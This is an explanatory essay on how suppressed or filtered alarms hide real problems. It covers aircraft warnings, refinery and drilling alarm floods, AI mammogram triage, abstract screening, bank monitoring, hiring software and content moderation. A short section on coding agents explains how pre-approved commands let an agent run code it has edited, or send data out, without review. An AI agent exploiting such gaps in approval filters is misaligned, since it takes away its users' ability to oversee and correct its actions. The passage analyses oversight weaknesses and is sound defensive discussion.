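An Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two copilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

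The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensors need enough airflow to measure this angle reliably, so if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle readings as invalid and turns the warning off, partly to prevent false warnings. This makes sense for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, but in a deep stall the measured speed can fall below 60 knots in flight.

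The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds by then, and neither copilot had mentioned it, so the cut-off can't explain why they initially failed to recognize the stall. It may have affected the captain more. He returned from a rest break at about the time the warning became intermittent, and the BEA concluded that its repeated stops and starts "certainly contributed" to his confusion. According to the magazine Flying, lowering the nose could also bring the angle readings back into the valid range and restart the warning. Pilots could therefore hear the warning when they made the correct movement, after it had been silent during the wrong one.

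The crew had other signs of a stall. The aircraft was shaking, its nose was high and it was losing altitude, eventually at more than 10,000 feet a minute. But the cockpit didn't display the angle of attack directly. The aircraft's computers had also detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the messages on the screen reported consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause.

Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. The BEA didn't conclude that an uninterrupted warning would have saved the aircraft. On a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discuss a European rule that requires a stall warning, once it starts, to continue until the angle of attack falls back to about where the warning began. Under this rule, designers can still distrust a sensor reading, but they can no longer treat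 its loss as evidence that the stall is over.

### The Boeing 737 MAX disagree alert

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert was supposed to warn pilots when readings from the left and right sensors differed.

Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* explains that the alert didn't work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet because Boeing had tied it to an optional display. Business Jet Traveler notes that the alert was supposed to be a standard feature.

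According to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert was broken and chose to wait nearly three years to fix it. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the delay. Nobody seems to have decided that pilots would be safer without the alert. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, airlines or pilots about the problem until after the first crash, in October 2018. Committee members DeFazio and Larsen said Boeing meanwhile kept building aircraft with the fault, in violation of the approved design.

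Boeing did not regard the alert as a safety feature. According to the Indonesian report on the first crash, quoted in the mailing-list post *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*, pilots could instead see airspeed, altitude, heading and engine thrust, and a shaking control column would warn them of a stall. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the shaking, and the alert could have helped pilots recognize that the sensors disagreed.

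This evidence shows that an alert can mislead pilots by staying off. On most of the fleet, the alert would have stayed off whatever the sensors measured, but a pilot who believed it worked could reasonably take its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed. The evidence doesn't establish that a working alert would have prevented either crash.

### The danger of too many alerts

These cases don't mean that cockpits should present every alert they can. Air France 447 is also among the strongest evidence against doing so.

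In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the long stall warning, an alert that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude sounded for 34 seconds. The BEA found that this alert "saturated" the sound environment in the cockpit, and could not rule out that it had kept the crew from identifying the stall warning. The pilots could have silenced the altitude alert with an unlit button, but one of them pressed the illuminated button next to it, which cancelled a different alert.

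The screen had a similar problem. Its messages replaced one another rapidly as their priorities changed, and reading them took attention away from flying. Removing less useful messages might have helped, but the crew also needed a message identifying the airspeed problem, and the system didn't provide one.

Earlier nuisance warnings may have mattered as well. On A330s that have lost some of their automatic protections, moderate turbulence can set off a brief stall warning at cruising altitude. In previous incidents studied by the BEA, crews tended to dismiss such warnings as spurious. Inhibiting brief warnings might make pilots take the remaining ones more seriously, but it could also delay the first warning of a real stall.

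### Collision warnings near the ground

In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Washington's Reagan National Airport. The collision raised the question of whether a deliberate inhibition of warnings still covered too much airspace.

The airliner in the Potomac River midair collision had a system that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and can then issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Designers block these instructions at low altitude, where a sudden maneuver could be dangerous. The NTSB found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the system worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented a resolution advisory that could have told the airline crew how to avoid the helicopter. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*,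 the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts. Its crew thought they could see the jet, and they were flying above the altitude permitted for their route.

An alert can tell pilots where another aircraft is without telling them to maneuver. In a simulation with different equipment, the NTSB found that the airline crew would have received spoken alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. Both gave the helicopter's direction and distance and said that it was below the airplane. This could have helped the pilots find the helicopter without telling them to maneuver abruptly close to the ground.

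In 2026, the NTSB recommended adding this kind of detail to spoken traffic alerts and changing the altitudes below which ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system, inhibits its alerts. A bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, would require the FAA to evaluate whether lowering those altitudes is feasible. The NTSB objected that this would not fully implement its recommendation, because the FAA could complete the evaluation and leave the altitudes unchanged.

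## Alarm suppression in plant control rooms

In a refinery or power station, one fault can set off alarms on much of the connected equipment. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Plants suppress alarms largely to prevent floods, so an operator can miss an important alarm either because someone suppressed it or because too many others arrived with it.

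More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A presidential commission criticized this, and its findings prompted much of the later research on alarm design, according to *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

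At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994, lightning started a fire. In the disruption, a valve stayed closed while the control system showed it as open, and liquid backed up into a drum on the line to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, reports 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The operators did not respond to the drum's high-level alarm. The drum overfilled, a pipe ruptured, and 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

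In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. But the report also lists poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### How many alarms are too many

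Most work on plant alarms draws on ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) compares the limits they set with those of the ASM Consortium, an industry group.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Guidance |
|---|---|
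| More than 10 | An alarm flood (ISA-18.2 and others) |
| 20 to 100, after an upset | "Hard to cope with" (EEMUA 191) |
| More than 50 at the peak | The plant should assess the effect of the alarms (ASM Consortium) |
| More than 100, after an upset | The operator will very likely stop using the alarm system (EEMUA 191) |

ISA-18.2 also recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of the time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant could therefore meet the target even if one operator spent nearly a whole shift in a flood.

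### Ways to reduce alarms

Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is 80% full. The table shows ways a plant could make the alarm sound less often, and how each could hide a real problem.

| Method | Effect on the tank's alarm | How it can hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which alarms should exist | Engineers delete it because another alarm seems to cover the same danger | The other alarm may fail, or may not cover every case |
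| Delay | It sounds only after the level has stayed above 80% for 30 seconds | The operator loses 30 seconds and never hears about shorter surges |
| Dead-band | Once on, it clears only when the level falls below 75% | If the level falls to 76% and rises again, there is no new alarm |
| Grouping | One message covers this tank and its neighbors | If a neighbor has already set off the message, this tank may add nothing noticeable |
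| Suppression by plant state | It stays off while the tank is out of use | Liquid may leak into the tank, or the software may have the wrong state |
| Shelving | An operator hides it for a limited time | The level may keep rising while the alarm is hidden |
| Removal from service | Maintenance staff turn it off during repairs | Staff may forget to turn it back on |

Suppressing alarms by plant state works much like inhibiting cockpit alerts during take-off. A related method uses some alarms to suppress others, so that a stopped pump doesn't also produce a low-flow alarm on every pipe it feeds.

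ISA-18.2 requires a plant to write an "alarm philosophy", a document that sets the rules for its alarms. A team then reviews each proposed alarm and keeps it only if it alerts the operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. According to exida, the team records the alarm's cause, the consequence of not responding, the time available and the expected action. Engineers can consult this record before they delete an alarm or change its limit.

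The standard covers delays, dead-bands, grouping and suppression logic under detailed design, and its life cycle includes a review of later changes. Removing an alarm from service requires a permit. The control system normally restores a shelved alarm after a set period, and designers can prevent some safety alarms from being shelved.

Engineers make most decisions about alarm suppression in advance, when they have time to think but can't foresee every combination of faults. Operators who shelve alarms during an event know more about the situation but may be badly overloaded.

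### Failed sensors at Texas City and Buncefield

An alarm can also stay silent because a sensor has failed. In 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled while workers were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The level instrument showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to activate. Explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The same year, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed after its level gauge failed and an independent safety switch neither sounded an alarm nor stopped the flow.

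exida classifies the silent alarm at Texas City as an instrument failure, and its account of Buncefield also describes failed equipment. Nobody had suppressed either alarm to spare the operators. Suppression usually leaves the reading intact, but at Texas City an operator who checked the level would have seen a reassuring number. Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out could have revealed the problem, but the display did not make the imbalance clear.

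A review of suppressed alarms wouldn't find a broken sensor. Finding one requires regular testing and an independent measurement. Management decisions can also leave operators relying on instruments already known to be faulty. The Texas City refinery, for example, started a unit despite earlier reports of faults in the tower's level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve.

### Deepwater Horizon

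Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, had silenced some of its alarms. The US Coast Guard (2011) reported testimony from the chief electronics technician that the crew routinely set several gas detectors to "inhibited". In this mode, a detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm, so false alarms would not wake sleeping crew members.

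Claims Journal (2010) reports technician Mike Williams's testimony that the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, was itself "inhibited". This appears to be the same testimony. According to the Coast Guard, a gas reading did not trigger the general alarm automatically, and someone in a control room had to activate it.

The officers on the bridge received gas alarms but did not sound the general alarm after two detectors had activated, although the rig's procedures required it. Nobody shut down the main engines, which could ignite gas. The officer on watch had no training or procedure for deciding when to shut them down, and doing so would also have cut the power that kept the rig in position over the well.

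The inhibition therefore doesn't explain why the bridge crew failed to act. It mattered more for people elsewhere, who couldn't see the panel and depended on someone to warn them. It is uncertain how much an automatic alarm would have helped them, because the first explosion came very soon after the first gas alarms on the bridge. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

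Some of the rig's safety equipment was also broken or bypassed. An audit seven months earlier had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The crew had bypassed a system meant to cut power to a control panel if gas might get in. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that crews across the whole fleet did the same.

### The Pryor Trust blowout

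In January 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma had a fatal blowout and fire after two drillers in succession had worked with the whole alarm system off. The drillers could silence one alarm, turn off the horn, or disable both the sounds and the visual warnings. Data from the system indicate that it was completely off for the last 14 hours, except for 20 seconds. The company that supplied the data had never compiled such records before and warned that they might be inaccurate.

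Heavy drilling fluid, called mud, normally keeps gas out of a well. Gas that gets in pushes mud back to the surface, so a rising level in the mud tanks is a warning sign. The drillers missed or did not respond to gains of 14, 31 and finally 119 barrels, although the tank readings were still on a screen beside them.

The CSB found that it probably wouldn't have helped if the drillers had left the alarms on. Most of the alarms would have had nothing to do with gas entering the well, because the system's settings didn't suit the work under way. The rig's owner, Patterson-UTI, required an alarm for a gain or loss of five barrels, but the system was set to alarm at a gain of 15 or a loss of 40. Even the required limits would have produced nuisance alarms for much of the operation.

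The CSB recommended alarms that change with the task. For example, the driller could select the current task with an icon, and the system could turn off the mud-pit alarms while the crew used a different tank. This should remove many false alarms, but a driller who had left the system on the setting for the other tank would have received no alarm for the final 119-barrel gain, which was in the mud pits.

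Practice drills did little to prepare the crew for an alarm that did not sound. The rig had held 76 gas-response drills since March 2017, but the driller himself started 59% of them, so those drills did not test whether he would notice the gas. In the drill that industry guidance recommends, a supervisor raises a float in the tank until an alarm goes off. This teaches drillers to respond quickly to the alarm, but they also need practice at spotting a rising level when no alarm sounds.

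Other rigs had the same problem. Modern offshore rigs produce between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms a week, according to a conference paper quoted by the CSB. The higher figure is about 50 every 10 minutes, day and night. The drillers' trade association has since published guidance on alarms, which the CSB (2025) judged to exceed its recommendation.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On September 20, 2022, the main control console for the affected units at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. That evening, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers drained some of it onto the ground, and the vapor ignited, killing two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.

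The drum's high-level alarm appeared at 6:10 p.m. in the color used for high-priority alarms. The control room did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm indicated that the level had risen further. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes, and the CSB concluded that this flood of alarms had probably delayed the response.

The alarm flood also hid the source of the liquid. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the most frequent alarm warned of high flow into the drum from another unit, the coker gas plant. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve sending naphtha to that unit stayed open until 7:04, after the fire had started.

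Suppression may have contributed too. While naphtha was filling a tower upstream of the drum, an operator shelved the tower's two high-level alarms. Shelving is for alarms an operator already knows about, so this may have been a reasonable way to reduce the alarm load. But it removed two reminders that liquid was building up on its way to the drum.

According to the CSB, dead-bands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and the operators could then have stopped the flow. The alarm counts support the first part of this claim more clearly than the second. Six repeating alarms made up 47.2% of the 765 alarms in those 75 minutes, but removing all six would still have left about 54 alarms every 10 minutes. Even if each of the 203 different alarms had sounded only once, the operators would have received 27 every 10 minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold of 10. To get below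 that threshold, the refinery would also have had to suppress some alarms entirely or stop the upset causing them. The CSB argued that a shutdown, or recirculating the liquid within the unit, would probably have given the operators time to find the source.

### Targets for floods and tests for filters

The refinery's monthly figures had given little warning of such a flood. They met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022, and on the day before the fire the console was in flood only 0.69% of the time. The CSB therefore recommended that the standard add targets for the number, duration, total alarms and peak rate of individual floods. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists the recommendation as open in May 2025 and says the International Society of Automation plans to carry it out. The CSB reports that the refinery's new operator now tracks floods daily and reviews each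 case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

These measures all improve when a plant suppresses alarms, whether or not the operators needed those alarms. Hiding Toledo's six most frequent alarms would have removed nearly half the total, but one of the six pointed to the source of the naphtha.

Machine-learning software could make the same mistake if it used operators' past responses to learn which alarms to hide. At Toledo, operators seem to have ignored the alarm about flow from the coker gas plant, so such software might have learned to treat it as a nuisance. A useful trial would have to measure how many alarms the software hid and how many of those were critical. Engineers could mark the alarms that an operator would have needed during past upsets, then replay the records of those upsets through the software.

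Replaying records can't show what operators would do with the shorter list. That requires a simulator experiment in which some operators have the filter, others don't, and all face the same upsets. Some of those upsets should include a critical alarm that the filter hides. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the benefit of a quieter control room but not how often operators notice a problem when its alarm is missing.

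## AI that clears cases before anyone reads them

Screening software can remove a whole case from a person's work, so nobody opens the mammogram, research paper or job application it clears. By contrast, when a plant suppresses an alarm, the temperature or pressure usually stays on a screen somewhere. The table outlines five uses of screening software.

| Use | What the software assesses | What people don't see | Who might still find a miss |
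|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | How likely a mammogram is to show cancer | Low-risk mammograms | The woman, her doctor or the next screening round |
| Literature reviews | Whether an abstract fits the review's criteria | The full text of rejected papers | A reader who knows the missing paper |
| Bank transactions | Whether a payment fits a suspicious pattern | Payments that fit no pattern, and types the bank doesn't monitor | Branch staff or the police |
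| Job applications | Whether an applicant meets set criteria | Rejected applications | The applicant, who rarely learns the reason |
| Coding agents | Whether an action needs approval | Actions that run without a request | Someone who reads the log or the changed code |

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the certificate covers only organized population screening, not women with symptoms. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% are normal. The certificate allows the software to report the clearly normal ones by itself, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

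The certificate doesn't mean that programs already work this way. MedTech Dive reports that the rollout will depend on each country's guidelines and readiness. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, the main study of Vara's system, in which 12 German screening sites used the AI to support double reading. The company funded the study, which included more than 460,000 women and found more cancers with AI support. Because the AI supported double reading, the study can't show how many cancers a program would miss if radiologists stopped reading the low-risk images.

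The best evidence on that question comes from AITIC, a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, that used a different product, Transpara. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software gave each exam a risk category from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, exams in categories 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read those in categories 8 to 10. Two radiologists without AI also read every exam in the usual way, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same 31,301 women.

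| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only the other strategy found | 54 | 24 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software cleared 19,917 exams, or 63.6% of the total. Eleven of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed were in those exams. Radiologists missed the other 13 while reading exams with AI support. The elusion rate, the share of cleared cases that are real problems, was therefore at least 11 in 19,917, or about one in 1,800.

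The 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were all in exams that radiologists read, so the gain must have come from how they read those exams with the software's help, not from the filter. A program could keep that gain and also have people read the low-risk exams, but this would take another 39,834 readings. Even if those readings found all 11 missed cancers, that would be about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with about 100 for the AI strategy. A program short of radiologists could probably save more lives by using that time elsewhere, for instance to screen more women.

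The higher recall rate is also a drawback of the strategy. About 220 more women were called back, and 30 more cancers were found. OncoDaily reports that the recall rate failed the trial's test for being no worse than standard practice.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. This overstates the AI's advantage, because the 11 exclude 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using it. Including them makes the comparison 24 to 54, which still favors the AI strategy. The company also reports that 91% of the cancers the AI missed had been detected by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see. It adds that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

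### How cancers in unread exams come to light

The researchers know about the 11 cancers only because two radiologists read the cleared exams anyway. A program that used the software to save work would not have those readings.

Even the trial probably didn't find every cancer in the cleared exams. Standard reading found 174 of the 228 cancers that the AI strategy found, or 76%. If standard reading found the same share of the cancers in cleared exams, those exams contained about 14 cancers rather than the 11 it found, and the number could be higher if the cancers were unusually subtle. Nine of the 11 were in exams that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray technique, although only 45% of the women had that type of exam. The software may be weaker on these exams, or radiologists may see more in them and so have caught more of the software's misses.

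In routine screening, a missed cancer may first appear as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled screen. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, interval cancers are often more aggressive and harder to treat. AITIC can't show which strategy leads to fewer of them, because every woman went through both and doctors could treat a cancer that either one found.

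MASAI, a Swedish trial, could make that comparison because it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. With about 50,000 women in each group, the difference is only about ten cancers, which could be due to chance. But according to ecancer, one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram in the AI group, so the trial didn't test AI as a filter.

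The 11 cancers in AITIC's cleared exams amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them had become interval cancers, the increase would have been larger than the difference of 0.21 per 1,000 in MASAI. This comparison is between two different programs, and it is pessimistic because some of these cancers would have grown slowly enough for the next screening round to catch them. Still, it shows that MASAI's result is weak support for removing the last human reader.

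A study of past tomosynthesis exams in Norway had similar results to AITIC. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that Moshina and colleagues used 30,724 exams to estimate what would have happened if radiologists had read only those the software rated as high-risk. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the screening program would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found. That percentage leaves out cancers that the original readers missed, so it isn't the software's overall miss rate. Yao and Chae also discuss a French study of the reverse arrangement, in which AI checks mammograms that people have already classified as normal. This doesn't reduce human reading, but the software can only add detections.

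Vara relies on a monitoring system called ATMON to make autonomous reporting safe. ATMON tracks equipment changes, the software's operating point, and each site's rates of cancer detection and recall, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. People then oversee the system as a whole instead of each case, and Vara argues that this monitoring provides the continuous human oversight that EU law requires.

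Such monitoring should detect a large fault, but a small rise in misses would be hard to see. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and finds 120 cancers. If the software starts to clear six more exams a year from women with cancer, the site finds 114, but chance alone commonly moves the yearly count by about 11 in either direction. Radiologists could look for misses directly by reading a sample of the cleared exams, but Vara doesn't mention such a check in its description of ATMON.

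### Normal chest X-rays

Companies also sell software that clears chest X-rays. SIIM's webinar announcement *AI in Practice* describes software from Oxipit, which the imaging firm Sectra recently bought, as AI that "safely clears normal chest exams from the worklist". The announcement is promotional and isn't evidence of how many abnormal X-rays the software clears.

Breast screening results may not carry over to chest X-rays. Screening mammograms are used to look for one disease, but a chest X-ray is "normal" only if it is free of many different ones, so a single sensitivity figure could hide poor performance on a rare condition. Misses would also be discovered differently. Women in screening programs get another mammogram after a fixed interval, but most people who have a chest X-ray have no repeat scheduled. They may return to the doctor if a symptom such as a cough persists, but a small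 tumor may cause no symptoms that would bring them back.

Some developers keep the radiologist in the process. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, Aidoc's First Read drafts a report on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist must approve it. Breakthrough designation can speed up the US regulator's review of a device but does not authorize its sale. A radiologist who examines the image can catch what the draft leaves out, although the experiment with false "Normal" labels on chest X-rays suggests that a reassuring draft would make this less likely.

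### Abstract screening for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find and combine all the research on a question. Reviewers search databases with broad terms, reject most papers after reading only the title and abstract, and read the rest in full. In *AgentSLR*, a test system for AI-assisted reviews of dangerous infectious diseases, an average of 9,132 papers per disease reached abstract screening. Of these, 1,102 went on to full-text screening and 395 to data extraction.

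In many AI systems that screen papers for systematic reviews, a language model gets the abstract and the review's criteria and decides whether to include the paper. If it rejects the paper, no later stage receives the full text. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested how much these early rejections affect the outcome, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers compared the model's final choices with those of epidemiologists who had reviewed the same papers.

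| What happened before the AI read full texts | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| AI screened the abstracts | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Epidemiologists screened the abstracts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| No abstract screening | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Recall is the share of relevant papers that the process keeps. The F1 score also falls when it keeps irrelevant ones.

The first stage limits what the whole process can find, because total recall is the abstract stage's recall multiplied by the full-text stage's. The full-text stage had a recall of about 0.9 without an AI abstract stage before it, so for the total to fall to 0.81, the abstract stage must have let through roughly 90% of the relevant papers. Out of 100 relevant papers, the abstract stage would have lost about ten and the full-text stage about nine more. Even a perfect full-text stage would recover only those nine.

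These results may make human abstract screening look better than it is. The reference list contains only papers that the epidemiologists had accepted, so a relevant paper they wrongly rejected from its abstract didn't count as a miss. The confidence intervals for the three methods also overlapped for most diseases, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Skipping AI abstract screening raised recall by eight percentage points. It also increased running time from 4.2 to 9.6 hours, raised the cost of converting papers to text from about \$37 to \$303, and let in more irrelevant papers, which people would have to remove. The researchers estimate that a review takes people 385 hours. Reviewers screen abstracts first because they can't read thousands of papers in full, but software can do so for a few hundred dollars. If a missing study could change a review's conclusion, skipping abstract screening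 looks like a good use of the money.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined why language models and people disagreed in six software engineering reviews covering more than 1,000 papers. In 49 disagreements, a model had rejected a paper that people included. Often, the abstract didn't contain the expected word. For example, in a review about women in open-source software, models rejected papers about people disengaging from projects because the abstracts didn't mention "participation" or "contribution". Models also read some terms too narrowly. One didn't count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, although the researcher counted any company that develops software.

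Losing papers at random mainly makes a review less precise. The errors that Mäntylä and colleagues describe are systematic, affecting papers that use different vocabulary or mention a finding only in the main text. If those papers tend to reach different conclusions, their absence will bias the review, and readers won't be able to tell from the included papers. The researchers attributed four of the 49 disagreements to human error rather than to the model.

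The way reviewers combine several models also acts as a threshold. In one of the six reviews, a person chose 33 of 445 papers. Three models agreed on 43, but accepting any paper that either of two models chose would have produced 228. The looser rule protects against misses but gives people five times as much to read. Most of these tests used small, inexpensive models more than a year old. Stronger models may understand the criteria better, which would raise the limit set by the first stage but not remove it.

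*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis* describes wrongly rejected papers as a permanent loss of evidence. The loss is permanent for the finished review, but the papers still exist, so someone could look for them by rescreening the rejected list, following the references in the included papers, or asking specialists what is missing. There is less time for a second search when a patient's cancer has been missed.

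### Transactions that TD Bank did not monitor

Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit. When a payment matches one of these patterns, the software creates an alert for an analyst, who decides whether to investigate. Laundering can go undetected because the payment matches no pattern or because the bank never sends that type of payment to the software.

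TD Bank used the second kind of filter on a very large scale. According to the US Justice Department's announcement of the bank's guilty plea in October 2024, its automated monitoring excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse (a network for electronic payments), most check activity, and numerous other types of transaction. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about \$18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

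That decision involved no score, and a lower alert threshold would not have helped, because the threshold applied only to the monitored 8%. The system's sensitivity could not exceed the share of suspicious transactions that entered it.

That share is unknown. The 92% figure doesn't mean that the bank missed 92% of money laundering, since criminals may have preferred the kinds of payment that it did monitor. Some exclusions can be sensible. Routine payroll transfers would produce many false alerts, leaving analysts less time for suspicious cases. But a bank needs evidence that an excluded type of payment carries little risk, and it has to keep checking as its products and customers change. The Justice Department said that TD Bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. Meanwhile, the bank's executives told departments to keep their budgets flat, even as profits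 and risks grew.

The announcement describes three money laundering networks that moved more than \$670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The largest moved over \$470 million, mainly by depositing large amounts of cash in branches, and gave employees gift cards. Cash deposits were not among the exclusions the announcement names, so the gap in monitoring can't fully explain this case. Branch employees could see the cash, and some suspected money laundering. They could report what the software missed, but the bank weakened this check too by telling branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

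### Job applications

Employers often receive more applications than anyone can read. Software may reject applicants who lack a qualification, or score them so that recruiters read only the highest-ranked. With scoring, the cutoff depends on how many applications a recruiter has time to read, as in any queue that nobody finishes.

The employer learns how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. If the software turns away good candidates, the vacancy still gets filled and nothing seems to have gone wrong. Rejected applicants know they were rejected but usually can't compare their results with other people's.

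The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and received an interview offer. The company settled in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. Two applications were enough to reveal the alleged filter because it was a fixed age rule. With software that weighs many features of a résumé, an applicant might need hundreds of altered applications to find a pattern.

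Recruiters who skim a thousand résumés will also overlook good candidates and may have their own biases. An employer can compare the two methods by having recruiters interview some randomly chosen applicants whom the software would have rejected.

### Actions that a coding agent takes without asking

Coding agents are AI systems that write software, run commands and change files. Their makers' documentation, including Anthropic's for Claude Code and OpenAI's for Codex, describes settings that control when the agent must ask a person before acting. Typically, the agent can read project files freely but needs permission for actions such as running an unfamiliar command or using the network. Users can approve some kinds of commands in advance, and some products can use another model to judge whether an action is risky.

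These settings filter requests for approval. An action that needs no approval runs before anyone reads about it. The user can often see it in a log afterward and can undo a bad edit if the project keeps earlier versions. But undoing the edit won't help if the agent has also sent a password to an outside server or deleted data that had no backup.

A rule can also approve more than the user intended. Suppose a user allows the agent to run a project's tests without asking. The command looks harmless and is the same every time, but it runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent can edit those files. The filter would have to examine what the command will do to assess the risk.

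Asking for approval of every action can backfire, as too many alarms can, because people may start approving requests without reading them. They may read ten requests about the riskiest actions more carefully, but this helps only if the dangerous action is among the ten.

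## Content moderation: harmful material no reviewer sees

Social media platforms use software to choose which posts their moderators see. Unlike a mammogram cleared by screening software, which goes into an archive, a cleared post goes out to the public, where users can report it. Reports give the platform a second chance to catch a miss, but they may not reach a moderator either.

### From upload to removal

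TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes how the company checks videos. Other large platforms use broadly similar steps.

1. Before a video appears, software compares it with known material. For child sexual abuse, TikTok uses lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organizations have already identified. Other tools look for close copies of videos that broke the rules before.
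2. Classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a violation is, examine the images, sound and text.
3. If the software finds no violation, the video goes live. If it is highly confident of one, it removes the video automatically. Cases in between go to a moderator.
4. Once the video is live, users can report it. TikTok may also send it to moderators because it has many views, even if nobody has complained.
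5. If TikTok removes the video, the person who posted it can appeal.

Once the software passes a video, moderators see it only if someone reports it or it gets a high view count. Fingerprint matching can't make up for a weak classifier when a recording is new, because its fingerprint isn't on any list.

### Flagged posts that nobody reviews

Even a flagged post may wait in a queue that moderators never finish. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software ranks the queue by importance instead of chronologically. Meta, Facebook's owner, says the main factors are how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Moderators had previously spent most of their time on user reports, too many of which concerned minor violations or none.

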